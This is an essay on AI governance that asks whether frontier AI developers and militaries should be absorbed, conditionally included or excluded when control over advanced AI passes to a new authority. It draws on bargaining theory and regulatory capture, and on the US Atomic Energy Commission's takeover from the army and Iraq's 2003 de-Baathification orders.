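# Including or excluding AI developers and armed forces when control over advanced AI changes hands

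## What would change hands, and who holds it now

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and for now those companies mostly decide how to train them, who may use them and when to switch them off. Control could pass to a national government, a consortium or an international body. Control has changed hands in other fields, as when the United States moved atomic energy from its army to a civilian commission after the Second World War, and when the American-led occupation of Iraq dissolved the old regime's army in 2003. Each time, the new authority had to decide what to do with the incumbents, meaning the people and organisations that held control, know-how or privileged use before it arrived. A new authority can include incumbents, include them on conditions, or exclude them. They may wreck the new arrangement if they are excluded, or end up running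 it if they are included. With AI, the incumbents are the companies that train the most capable models (frontier developers) and the armed forces that already use the systems.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes several routes governments might take. In one, a "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher favour another, an international capacity to halt dangerous development. They leave open how a national project would bring in existing developers. Control could also change hands in small steps. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and national-security vetoes, and that by this measure it has already begun.

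### The parts of control

The model itself is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the system or alter it. Frontier developers mostly keep their best weights secret, but they don't keep all of them on their own premises. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host services that run Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that the developer may lack operational control over that hardware. Secrecy also gives developers only a short lead, because some of their competitors publish their weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best of these open models about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026. An authority that took custody of today's closed weights and did nothing more would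 therefore hold a lead of a few months.

Computing power, or compute, is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard chip.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Where the hardware comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, principally from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
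| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its parent, SpaceX |

The intervals are too wide to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. For a transfer of control, the ranking matters less than the last column, which shows that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The five medians in the table add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, while Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million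 by then. So an authority could take over all the compute these developers use and still leave more than half of the world's AI compute in other hands.

Investors, customers and cloud companies hold the money. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and had $4.5 billion in revenue, so outside capital had to cover the difference and all its other costs. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year. Whoever takes control will also have to pay these bills or let the systems fall behind.

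No government can requisition skilled staff as it can a data centre, because a court order can't make researchers work well or stay. Much of what they know about why training runs fail, or which safety tests to distrust, exists only in their heads and their habits of working together.

The remaining part, permission to deploy, is split between developers and governments. The developer usually decides whether to release a model. Kalash lists several ways governments can influence that decision, including export controls, the allocation of compute, procurement, and vetoes on security grounds. A legislature could move this part to a new authority without transferring any chips or shares, but the authority would then be ruling on systems that other people understand better.

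### Four kinds of insider, two kinds of soldier

The phrase "the labs" covers several parties whose interests diverge as soon as someone proposes a transfer. Owners hold shares and want what those shares are worth. Executives hold authority, which a buyer can take away even while paying the owners in full. Technical staff hold the know-how. Many of them could find work elsewhere within weeks, and some care more about how the technology turns out than about who employs them. The organisation itself, as a legal body, holds the weights, the cloud contracts and the working routines, and it can outlast a complete change of owners, executives and staff.

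In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal had gone. The board had the legal power to decide, but that was not enough without the staff. A new authority that acquired only the legal power would also need the staff's cooperation.

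For armed forces, the role of user also needs to be separated from the role of governor. As a user, a military buys access to a model and applies it to intelligence, planning or logistics. As a governor, it would have a vote or a veto over what developers train and release. A defence ministry can depend on a model every day and have no say in its training, though it still has a customer's leverage, including the power to drop a supplier, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Anthropic. Kalash warns that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firewalls between the roles. A military that governed the systems it wanted to buy would face the same conflict.

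### From absorption to exclusion

Under full absorption, owners keep their shares, executives take seats on the new governing board, and the company runs the systems much as before. In a weaker form, the company becomes a contractor that operates the systems but no longer decides what they are used for. The authority can instead buy out the owners and hire the staff.

Conditional inclusion lets incumbents stay if they accept monitoring, disclose what they know or surrender certain powers. It may include a guarantee that expires on a set date, known as a sunset clause. Lustration is harsher. The authority screens each official for ties to the former regime, then publishes those ties or removes the official. Full exclusion removes all incumbents at once from ownership, posts, contracts and decisions, which is roughly what happened to Iraq's army.

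An authority need not apply the same treatment to everyone. It might pay off the owners, retire the executives, keep the engineers under monitoring and leave the military as a customer with no vote. Whether the labs should be included therefore depends on which people and which part of control are in question.

### Why an incumbent may refuse a fair offer

The standard term for those who try to break a settlement is "spoilers", which comes from the study of civil wars. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 1997) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. For AI, the term is more useful if it covers any party that can wreck a settlement and gains by doing so, because a developer might do this without violence, through lawsuits, mass resignations, a move abroad or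 a leak of the model weights.

Spoilers can work from inside a settlement as well as outside it. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000, a later version under the same title) gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, which signed Cambodia's peace accords and then refused to demobilise its soldiers. Stedman also sorts spoilers by what they want. A limited spoiler has a specific demand, which the other parties may be able to meet. A greedy spoiler asks for more when it risks little by asking. A total spoiler wants all the power and signs agreements only as a tactic. Concessions can work on a limited spoiler but not on a total one, and the two may look alike at the negotiating table. Stedman found that mediators offered concessions so often that they seemed to do it by default, without much thought about whom they were dealing with.

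Some parties refuse a deal not because their aims are extreme but because they doubt the other side will keep it. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) begins with two sides dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31 leaves both better off than a fight. One of Fearon's explanations for why sides fight anyway is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both prefer can fail because one of them will later have a reason to break it. The problem is especially bad when the two sides are bargaining over a source of power. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin in 1939, partly because the Finns expected him to use the new position to press for more. Model weights and research teams seem much like those islands, since whoever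 gains them could use them to press for more.

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found the same difficulty in data on wars between 1940 and 1990. Negotiation settled 55% of the wars between states but only 20% of the civil wars. Yet 17 of the 41 civil wars reached formal negotiations, and nearly all of those produced at least a draft ceasefire. Walter argues that civil wars were harder to settle because the rivals had to disarm and merge their forces, after which neither could enforce the deal or survive a betrayal. Talks succeeded when an outside power guaranteed the terms and usually failed when none did. An AI company that hands over its weights risks its business rather than its members' lives, so its fear should be milder. But in both cases the incumbent gives up its leverage before finding out whether the promise will be kept.

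A small illustration, with invented numbers, puts the pieces together. An incumbent accepts an offer when

q·x ≥ p·v − c

where x is the value of the offer, q the chance that the authority keeps its promise, p the chance that resistance succeeds, v what resistance would preserve, and c what resistance costs. The right-hand side is Fearon's value of fighting, and q is the commitment problem written as a number. Let v be 100, p 0.4 and c 10. Resistance is then worth 30. An offer of 50 sounds far better, but if the incumbent gives the promise only an even chance (q = 0.5), the offer is worth 25 and the incumbent refuses. At q = 0.7 the same offer is worth 35, and the incumbent accepts.

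The transfer itself may make q low, because it weakens the incumbent's ability to resist. Suppose the incumbent's chance of successful resistance drops from 0.4 to 0.1 once the weights and the engineers have moved. Resistance is then worth nothing (0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0), so the authority could withdraw the entire 50 without provoking a fight. The incumbent can work this out before signing. Payment in advance avoids the problem, since 30 in cash on the first day is worth as much as 60 promised at even odds. That suits owners, who want money. It does little for an executive who wants a lasting role, or for researchers who want a say over safety, because nobody can deliver future influence in advance.

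The formula is crude because it counts a broken promise as worth nothing and treats the incumbent as one person, although owners, executives and staff would each put in different numbers.

### Why the authority may not want to make one

The new authority has the opposite worry, that whoever it admits will take it over. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss define capture as a regulated industry intentionally and repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. They suspect that weak capture is common. The economist George Stigler took an older and gloomier view, arguing in 1971 that regulation is as a rule "acquired by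 the industry" (quoted in Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*).

Carpenter and Moss also say accusations of capture need better evidence than they usually come with. Their example is a much-quoted letter of 1892, in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission, because he expected such a body to come to share the railroads' view as it aged. The letter proves that Olney, who had a stake in the matter, expected capture, but not that capture happened.

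It is at least reasonable to expect AI companies to capture their regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to fast innovation, concentrated resources and the information gap between companies and officials. Policymakers who know that they lack expertise ask for it from the firms that have it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that capture in general does not require bribery. It also argues that advanced AI threatens lawyers, universities, health care, finance and the media, so they too have reasons to bend an AI regulator to their purposes. This weakens the case for excluding developers, because those groups could still influence the regulator.

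How exposed the authority is depends on whose support it needs. William Riker's size principle, as quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, holds that people build coalitions only as large as they believe will win, because every extra member wants a share. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* (2020), which sets out the theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, defines the "winning coalition" as the smallest set of people whose support keeps a leader in power. Leaders reward a small coalition with private benefits but have to provide public goods if the coalition is large. On this reasoning, an AI authority that depended on three companies and a defence ministry would reward them with contracts and exemptions. The theory's statistical support is weaker than its logic, because *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) found that the method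 behind the main results biases them by leaving out relevant variables.

The two fears reinforce each other, as the invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the authority gains 60 in skill and continuity by admitting a developer, but loses 150 if it is captured. Admission is then worthwhile only if the chance of capture is below 0.4. The developer doubts the authority's promise (q = 0.5) and asks for a veto on the governing board, which would let it enforce the deal itself and raise q to 0.7. The veto would also raise the chance of capture from 0.3 to 0.5. The developer refuses the offer of 50 without the veto, but including it would give the authority an expected loss of 15. An outside party able to enforce the authority's promise would raise q without giving the developer a veto. A court might do this for a company dealing with its own government, though courts are better at enforcing compensation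 than influence. It is much harder to say who could do it for a company or an army under an international body.

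## American atomic energy, 1945 to 1974: a civilian agency takes over from the army

When the United States transferred control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian agency, both organizations answered to the President. He commanded the army, appointed the civilians who replaced it, and could settle any dispute between them. He could therefore enforce the promises made in the transfer from the start.

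The incumbent was the Manhattan Engineer District, the part of the Army Corps of Engineers that built the first atomic bombs. Some current proposals for AI take it as a model. General Leslie Groves ran the project from 1942. About 130,000 people worked on it at its wartime peak, according to a history by the Department of Energy, which now oversees the American weapons laboratories. Most of them worked for companies and universities. The government paid for and owned the big plants, and Groves hired firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide to run them.

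### The army's bill and the scientists' revolt

In July 1945, a few weeks before Hiroshima, a group of senior officials and science administrators called the Interim Committee drafted a law for the peacetime control of atomic energy. The draft proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and responsibilities much like those of the Manhattan Project. It became the May–Johnson bill, which Truman urged Congress to pass quickly in October 1945. Groves testified for it, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led American war research.

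The scientists split, roughly by seniority. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had misgivings but thought the bill acceptable. Many of their colleagues at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories opposed it. They had put up with military control of research during the war and wanted to share their work freely again. They particularly disliked the penalties for security violations, of up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Edward Condon, a physicist who later advised the Senate on atomic energy, told the American Institute of Physics that a meeting in Chicago began the fight against "General Groves' contingent". The scientists lobbied in Washington, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre. Late in the year Truman withdrew his support.

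Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, set up a special committee, held daily hearings, and on 20 December introduced a substitute bill that put civilians in charge. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and its military presence too small. He also wanted the commissioners to be part-time, because he expected more eminent people to accept such posts, and he wanted the army to keep the bombs. He lost on both of those points. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June 1946 and the House on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

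The secrecy rules that the scientists ended up with, though, were harsher than those in the bill they had defeated. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* allowed death or life imprisonment for anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States, but only if a jury recommended the sentence.

### What the army lost and what it kept

Congress directed the President to transfer the army's atomic property to a new Atomic Energy Commission, run by five full-time commissioners. The transfer covered all fissionable material, all atomic weapons and their parts, the plants, the patents and the contracts. The Commission also became the owner of all privately held fissionable material in the country and had to compensate the previous owners.

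Senator Vandenberg, who had blocked the army's bill, also gave the army its main foothold in the civilian system. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, he proposed that officers monitor the civilian commission. His first version would have let them review anything that bore on national defence, but he narrowed it to military applications after scientists protested. Congress created the Military Liaison Committee on these lines, and the War and Navy Departments chose its members.

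The Commission had to consult these officers on every matter that the officers themselves considered military, including the manufacture and storage of bombs, and keep them fully informed. They had no vote, but they could make written recommendations. If they thought a decision harmed the armed forces, they could refer it to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and if either secretary agreed, he could take it to the President for a final ruling. Congress kept the officers' committee in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* and replaced it only in 1986.

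Two other provisions favoured the military. A serving officer had to head the Commission's Division of Military Application, and the President could at any time direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces or allow the forces to make their own. This presidential power mattered more in the long run, because a President could use it to return the bombs to the army without asking Congress.

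### The same people under new management

Truman named the commissioners in late October 1946. The chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The commissioners held their first formal meeting on 13 November and spent about two weeks touring the sites, while the army continued to run the project. The army transferred the project to the commission at midnight on 31 December. The Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, had urged the commissioners to take over as soon as possible.

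In its first report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) counted more than 5,000 direct employees, military and civilian, in December 1946, and more than 50,000 people working for the contractors who operated the plants. The Commission told everyone who transferred to keep doing their jobs as they had under the army, so these figures also roughly describe the workforce just after the transfer. The workforce had already fallen sharply from its wartime 130,000 before the transfer, under Groves, who by the end of 1945 had shut one uranium plant, put part of another on standby and closed half of Hanford's chemical separation works.

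The contractors stayed as well.

| Site | Work | Operator at the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Electromagnetic separation of uranium | Tennessee Eastman |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Gaseous diffusion of uranium | Carbide & Carbon Chemicals, part of Union Carbide |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | General nuclear research (Clinton Laboratories) | Monsanto |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium production | General Electric |
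| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapons research | University of California |
| Chicago, Illinois | Nuclear research (Argonne) | University of Chicago |

DuPont had built Hanford for a fee of one dollar and wanted to leave the business after the war, so Groves replaced it with General Electric in 1946. One of General Electric's conditions was a government-funded atomic laboratory near its works in Schenectady, New York. Tennessee Eastman and Monsanto gave up their Oak Ridge contracts within about a year of the transfer, and Union Carbide took over from both. The University of California ran Los Alamos on its own until 2006.

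Several of the army's managers also moved to the Commission. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who had run the Manhattan District day to day, became acting deputy general manager. The former director of operations at Oak Ridge took charge of production, and Groves agreed to act as a consultant. Lilienthal called the workforce's experience and loyalty the greatest asset the Commission had acquired, in remarks that the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge reprinted in *Lilienthal and Groves comments on CEW transfer to AEC*.

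Congress required contractors to accept frequent inspection, report on their work and get permission before subcontracting any of it. It also required the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of everyone with access to restricted data. Waiting for these investigations could have emptied the laboratories for months, so Congress let people to whom the army had already given access keep working while the FBI investigated them. Another clause barred anyone from the bomb project from using confidential knowledge of uranium deposits to stake a claim on public land.

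The Commission reported that operations had continued without interruption during its first four weeks. It was judging its own work, so the claim calls for some caution, but later historians don't contradict it. They add that the organisation it took over was in poor shape. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the second volume of the Commission's official history, describes the establishment of 1947 as little more than the remnants of the wartime organisation. Many of the best-known scientists had left Los Alamos in the months after the war, and for most of 1946 nobody could tell those who remained whom they would be working for. The programme probably suffered more during the seventeen months between Hiroshima and the handover than from the handover itself.

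Hewlett and Duncan also show that the army's supporters soon tested the new arrangement. At the Senate hearings on the commissioners' appointments in January 1947, Vandenberg asked how often Lilienthal had consulted Groves. Lilienthal admitted that they had not met since the day of the transfer. Vandenberg declared that he would not accept "a single closed door" to the liaison committee, but said the next day that he did not expect the officers to attend every meeting. A few days later Patterson telephoned to ask what Lilienthal thought of putting Groves on the committee, although its chairman had already heard of the appointment the day before. Lilienthal answered that a man who had once run the whole project would probably cause problems in a half-supervisory post.

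The official histories should be used as evidence with some care, since Hewlett was the Commission's own historian. He and Duncan write that the Commission never asked them to change an interpretation and removed only classified material. But The President and the Bomb, an online guide to documents on presidential control of nuclear weapons, warns that, by Hewlett's own account, officials could modify his volumes.

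### The argument over who held the bombs

The stockpile that the Commission took over probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. In bombs of that period, the nuclear core, or capsule, was stored separately from the casing and explosives, and specialists put the two together before use. A President could therefore hand over one part and hold back the other.

James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked Truman for custody of the bombs in July 1948, about four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The military argued that the people who would have to use the weapons in an emergency should already have them and know how they behaved, and that a handover at the outbreak of war would waste hours. Lilienthal replied that the bombs still needed constant attention from the scientists who designed them, and that civilian control would not mean much if soldiers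 held the weapons. Truman refused the request and, by Lilienthal's account, told the meeting that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

Truman then yielded custody to the armed forces in stages. In the summer of 1950, around the start of the Korean War, he let the air force store bombs without their capsules at bases abroad. In April 1951, days before he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, he ordered the Commission to release nine capsules to the air force. Hewlett and Duncan call this release a break in civilian custody. In September 1952 Truman approved a general formula under which the armed forces would hold the weapons stored overseas and enough at home to be ready for an emergency, and the Commission would hold the rest.

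From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military had custody of nearly every American nuclear weapon, according to the same online guide's entry on the *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Congress barely changed the section on custody when it rewrote the law in 1954, and did not need to, since the original Act already allowed weapons to be delivered to the military. The army had been completely excluded from custody of the cores for a little over four years.

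Civilians kept some control after the armed forces gained custody of the weapons, because the forces still could not use one without the President's authority, given directly or delegated in advance. Truman had also kept the cores out of military hands through the Berlin crisis and the worst months of the Korean War, when some commanders were asking for them. But Lilienthal had argued that physical possession itself mattered, and he lost that argument.

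### Shutting out Britain

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement at Hyde Park, New York, that the partnership would continue. Bush, Roosevelt's adviser on the bomb, learned of it only when Roosevelt asked him for a briefing some days later, and the senators who wrote the 1946 Act did not know of it. The Act barred any exchange of information with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. It also forbade the Commission to supply fissionable material to any foreign government, and its secrecy rules covered weapons. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, protested to Truman in June 1946, but Truman signed the Act. Around the same time, Truman's government was recruiting Germany's rocket engineers.

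Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. Britain still had some bargaining power, because wartime agreements gave it a share of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo and a right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In January 1948 it gave up the right to be consulted, and temporarily gave up its share of the ore, in return for limited exchanges of technical information. Talks on a fuller partnership failed in 1950, after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist Britain had sent to Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

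Britain, which the 1946 Act had cut off from American weapons information, tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The 1954 Act allowed somewhat more cooperation with allies, and in 1958 Congress amended it so that the United States could share weapons designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own. Only Britain, having built its own bombs, met that condition, and the two governments signed an agreement that July.

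Fuchs and other agents passed information about the project to Soviet intelligence during the war, before the United States excluded Britain in 1946. His spying is therefore a weak defence of that decision, though it is the one usually given. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Exclusion may well have kept later American work, including the early hydrogen bomb research, from Fuchs, who had returned to a senior post in Britain. But Britain spent years and a good deal of scarce money repeating work that its own scientists had helped to do. The United States lost less, though it went without British help for over a decade.

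A public statute gave the army a right to be heard and a procedure for using it, whereas the promise to Britain was in a paper that the people writing the law had never seen. The President who signed that paper had since died.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos during the war, and in January 1947 he became chairman of the General Advisory Committee, nine outside experts whom the President appointed to advise the Commission. Groves had cleared him in 1943 despite his left-wing associations from before the war, and the Commission reviewed his file in 1947 and kept him.

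In October 1949, after the Soviet test, Oppenheimer's committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled it three months later. By late 1953 Oppenheimer was only an occasional consultant, and Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners who had agreed to keep him in 1947, chaired the Commission. It suspended his clearance that December. Nichols, by then its general manager, signed the letter of charges, which listed Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb alongside his old associations. A board heard the case in April and May 1954, and on 29 June, the day before his contract was due to expire, the commissioners voted four to one against restoring his clearance.

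The Commission could have let Oppenheimer's clearance lapse instead of revoking it. The decision damaged its relations with people it still depended on. Hundreds of staff at Los Alamos signed a protest, and many physicists shunned Edward Teller, who had testified against Oppenheimer, for decades. They had learned that a security rule meant to catch spies could also remove an adviser who gave unwelcome advice. The weapons programme did not suffer in any obvious way, since the Commission had tested a hydrogen device in 1952 and no longer depended on Oppenheimer's advice. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

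### Promoter and regulator

Under the 1946 Act the government owned the whole nuclear industry, so there were no private nuclear companies to regulate. But from its first month the Commission planned to bring in electrical, chemical and utility companies to prepare for industrial uses. The 1954 Act created a private nuclear power industry (Holl, Anders and Buck 1985, *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*). Companies could now own reactors under licence, and Congress told the Commission both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it. Some of these companies already worked with the Commission. General Electric, for example, was running Hanford for the Commission while it developed reactors to sell to utilities, which needed the Commission's licence to build them.

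The conflict showed almost at once. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor, later named Fermi 1, on Lake Erie about thirty miles from Detroit. The Commission's own safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The Commission withheld their report and issued a construction permit. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, told Congress about the warning, and a trade union challenged the permit all the way to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though without harming anyone outside.

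In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the Commission was failing to apply a new environmental law to reactor licences. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the Commission's own experts testified that they doubted its rules on emergency cooling. Congress dissolved the agency in 1974 and split its work between new regulatory and research bodies, as EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established* recounts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and weapons and reactor development went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

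Only some of this was capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which is the industry's own doing. Congress had written the Commission's duty to promote atomic energy into the law before there was much of an industry. Keeping the contractors made things worse, because the people who understood reactors well enough to question them mostly worked for the Commission or for firms that wanted its business. Even so, Congress could have kept every contractor in 1947 and still given licensing to a separate agency in 1954, instead of waiting until 1974.

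### Was it a success?

The transfer from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission worked as a handover. Production continued, no one in the army refused to cooperate, and the Commission was testing new weapons by the spring of 1948. By the end of 1952 it had a real arsenal, a much larger set of plants and about a dozen experimental or research reactors.

The stronger complaint a sceptic could make is that the army lost control of the agency but still got the programme it wanted. Hewlett and Duncan organise their whole volume around the Commission's shift from hopes for peaceful atomic energy to the production of weapons. The liaison committee probably does not deserve much of the blame, or the credit, for that shift. Lilienthal himself told the Senate in January 1947 that the Commission's first responsibility for the moment was weapons, and any American agency would have built more of them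 after the Soviet test and the invasion of South Korea.

The handover went well mostly because the people whose cooperation it needed had to give up so little. Contractors had never owned the plants, so they lost no property. Engineers kept their jobs and officers kept their careers, and if the army disliked a decision, it could appeal to its own commander-in-chief. Britain and the people of Detroit fared badly, and they had no such protection. Nobody in Washington was bound to hear an appeal from Britain, and the people of Detroit had no equivalent of the military's liaison committee, which had a right to read the Commission's papers.

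## Iraq in 2003 and South Africa in 1994: dismissing or keeping the old army and civil service

The soldiers and officials of a fallen regime usually have nobody to appeal to, unlike the American army officers who lost the atomic bomb project to civilians in 1947 and could still appeal to the President who commanded them. In May 2003 the American-led occupation of Iraq dismissed senior members of the ruling party from public jobs and dissolved the army. In 1994 South Africa's first democratically elected government kept most of the soldiers and civil servants who had worked for apartheid, the system of white minority rule, and gave the outgoing ruling party seats in the cabinet. Iraq went through years of insurgency and civil war, and South Africa did not. The two countries differed in much more than their personnel policies, so this comparison alone doesn't show that new rulers should keep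 the old staff, as people often conclude.

### Orders 1 and 2

Saddam Hussein governed Iraq through the Baath Party, an Arab nationalist party that had seized power in 1968. *A Bitter Legacy* (2013), written by Sissons and Al-Saiedi for the International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ), examines the later purge of the party's members. Many Iraqis joined the party for their careers. Members had better access to government jobs and promotions, and their children got extra marks in the final school examination. Full membership had once taken five or six years of training, but by the 1990s, according to the report, a recruit could get it in less than one. Rank in the party was therefore a poor guide to what a person believed or had done.

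American forces took Baghdad on 9 April 2003. The United States and Britain then set up the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) to govern Iraq. Its head, the American diplomat L. Paul Bremer, arrived on 12 May. Four days later the CPA issued Order 1, which removed everyone in the Baath Party's top four ranks from public employment and barred them from it in future (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2003). CPA officials were also to interview the top three layers of managers in every ministry, state company, university and public hospital, and dismiss any who were full party members, whatever their rank.

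A week later, the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) issued Order 2, which dissolved the army, navy and air force, the defence ministry, the intelligence services and Saddam's militias. It also cancelled all military ranks and released all conscripts. Dismissed employees would get a termination payment, though the order did not say how much. Senior party members would get neither this payment nor a pension. The CPA presumed that every officer from colonel upwards was a senior party member unless he could show otherwise. Bremer kept the police because he needed them on the streets.

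The second order reversed President George W. Bush's decision, made only ten weeks earlier, to keep and reform part of the Iraqi army. *Occupying Iraq* (Dobbins 2009), a history of the CPA for the research organisation RAND, traces the change to the Pentagon, where officials decided in April and May that there was no army left to keep. Jay Garner, the retired general whom Bremer replaced, objected to both orders. Bremer briefed Bush and the National Security Council on 22 May, the day before he signed Order 2, and nobody spoke against it. Frank Miller, the council's senior official on Iraq, later said that most of those present had no warning of it.

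### How many lost their jobs

Nobody knows how many civilians the purge removed, partly because the party's membership records disappeared in the looting after Baghdad fell. The CPA expected about 20,000, or roughly 0.1% of the population. Garner and the former head of the CIA's Baghdad station thought 50,000 more likely. *US Blunders in Iraq* (Pfiffner 2010) puts the total at 85,000 to 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers. *De-Baathification Statistics* (Cole 2005) reports that Ali al-Lami, a member of the Iraqi commission that later ran the purge, said it had affected no more than 100,000 people. He said 80% of them came from the lowest of the four banned ranks and could return to ordinary posts.

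Some of the gap comes from counting different things. The CPA's 20,000 was a forecast for its own order, whereas al-Lami gave his figure two years later, after Iraqi politicians had widened the purge. But the forecast was probably too low from the start. According to Sissons and Al-Saiedi, the commission estimated that about 65,000 civilian public employees had held one of the top four ranks. That estimate is also uncertain, because the commission calculated it from a party booklet of the mid-1990s.

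The losses were uneven. Pfiffner reports that the health ministry lost a third of its staff and eight of its twelve most senior officials. The CIA's station chief had warned Bremer that he was about to dismiss the people who kept the electricity, water and transport running.

Order 2 affected many more people. The Coalition Provisional Authority papers show that Bremer, in a memo to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, counted some 400,000 employees of the defence ministry alone. Many were conscripts who were probably glad to go home, but about 230,000 were officers and non-commissioned officers who had lost their careers.

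### Who decided on exemptions

Bremer could exempt people from Order 1, and on 3 June the Coalition Provisional Authority set out a procedure. Military investigators in the ministries would find out who had belonged to the party. Committees of one officer and two civilians, one of them Iraqi, would then hear appeals and requests for exemption. They had to consider whether the applicant was willing to denounce the party, had left it before 16 April 2003, had exceptional qualifications, still had the respect of colleagues, or had joined only to keep a job or support a family. None of these guaranteed an exemption.

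The procedure hardly had time to work, because that same month Bremer cancelled all the exemptions that other officials had granted without his explicit approval. In July his senior adviser on governance, Ryan Crocker, warned him that officials were applying the purge differently from place to place, that it was reaching well beyond Saddam's hard core, and that exemptions were taking too long. Crocker thought Iraqis would judge individual cases better than Americans could.

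Bremer agreed, and in August he handed responsibility to the Governing Council, a body of Iraqi politicians he had appointed the month before. The council gave the job to Ahmad Chalabi, a returned exile who had pressed Washington for a deep purge. His deputy was Nuri al-Maliki, a future prime minister. In September their commission cancelled the exemptions given to members of the fourth rank and extended the ban to the press and civil society. It published no criteria for appeals, and most of its staff came from Shia political factions.

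In November Bremer ratified the commission's decisions but tried to guarantee people facing dismissal written notice, a chance to reply and an appeal to an independent body. Sissons and Al-Saiedi found that the commission left these safeguards out of its own rules. In December Bremer told his staff to stop taking part in the purge, and within days he asked them whether to suspend it. In 2004 he overrode the Governing Council to rehire several thousand teachers. He later acknowledged that giving Iraqi politicians control of the purge had been a mistake.

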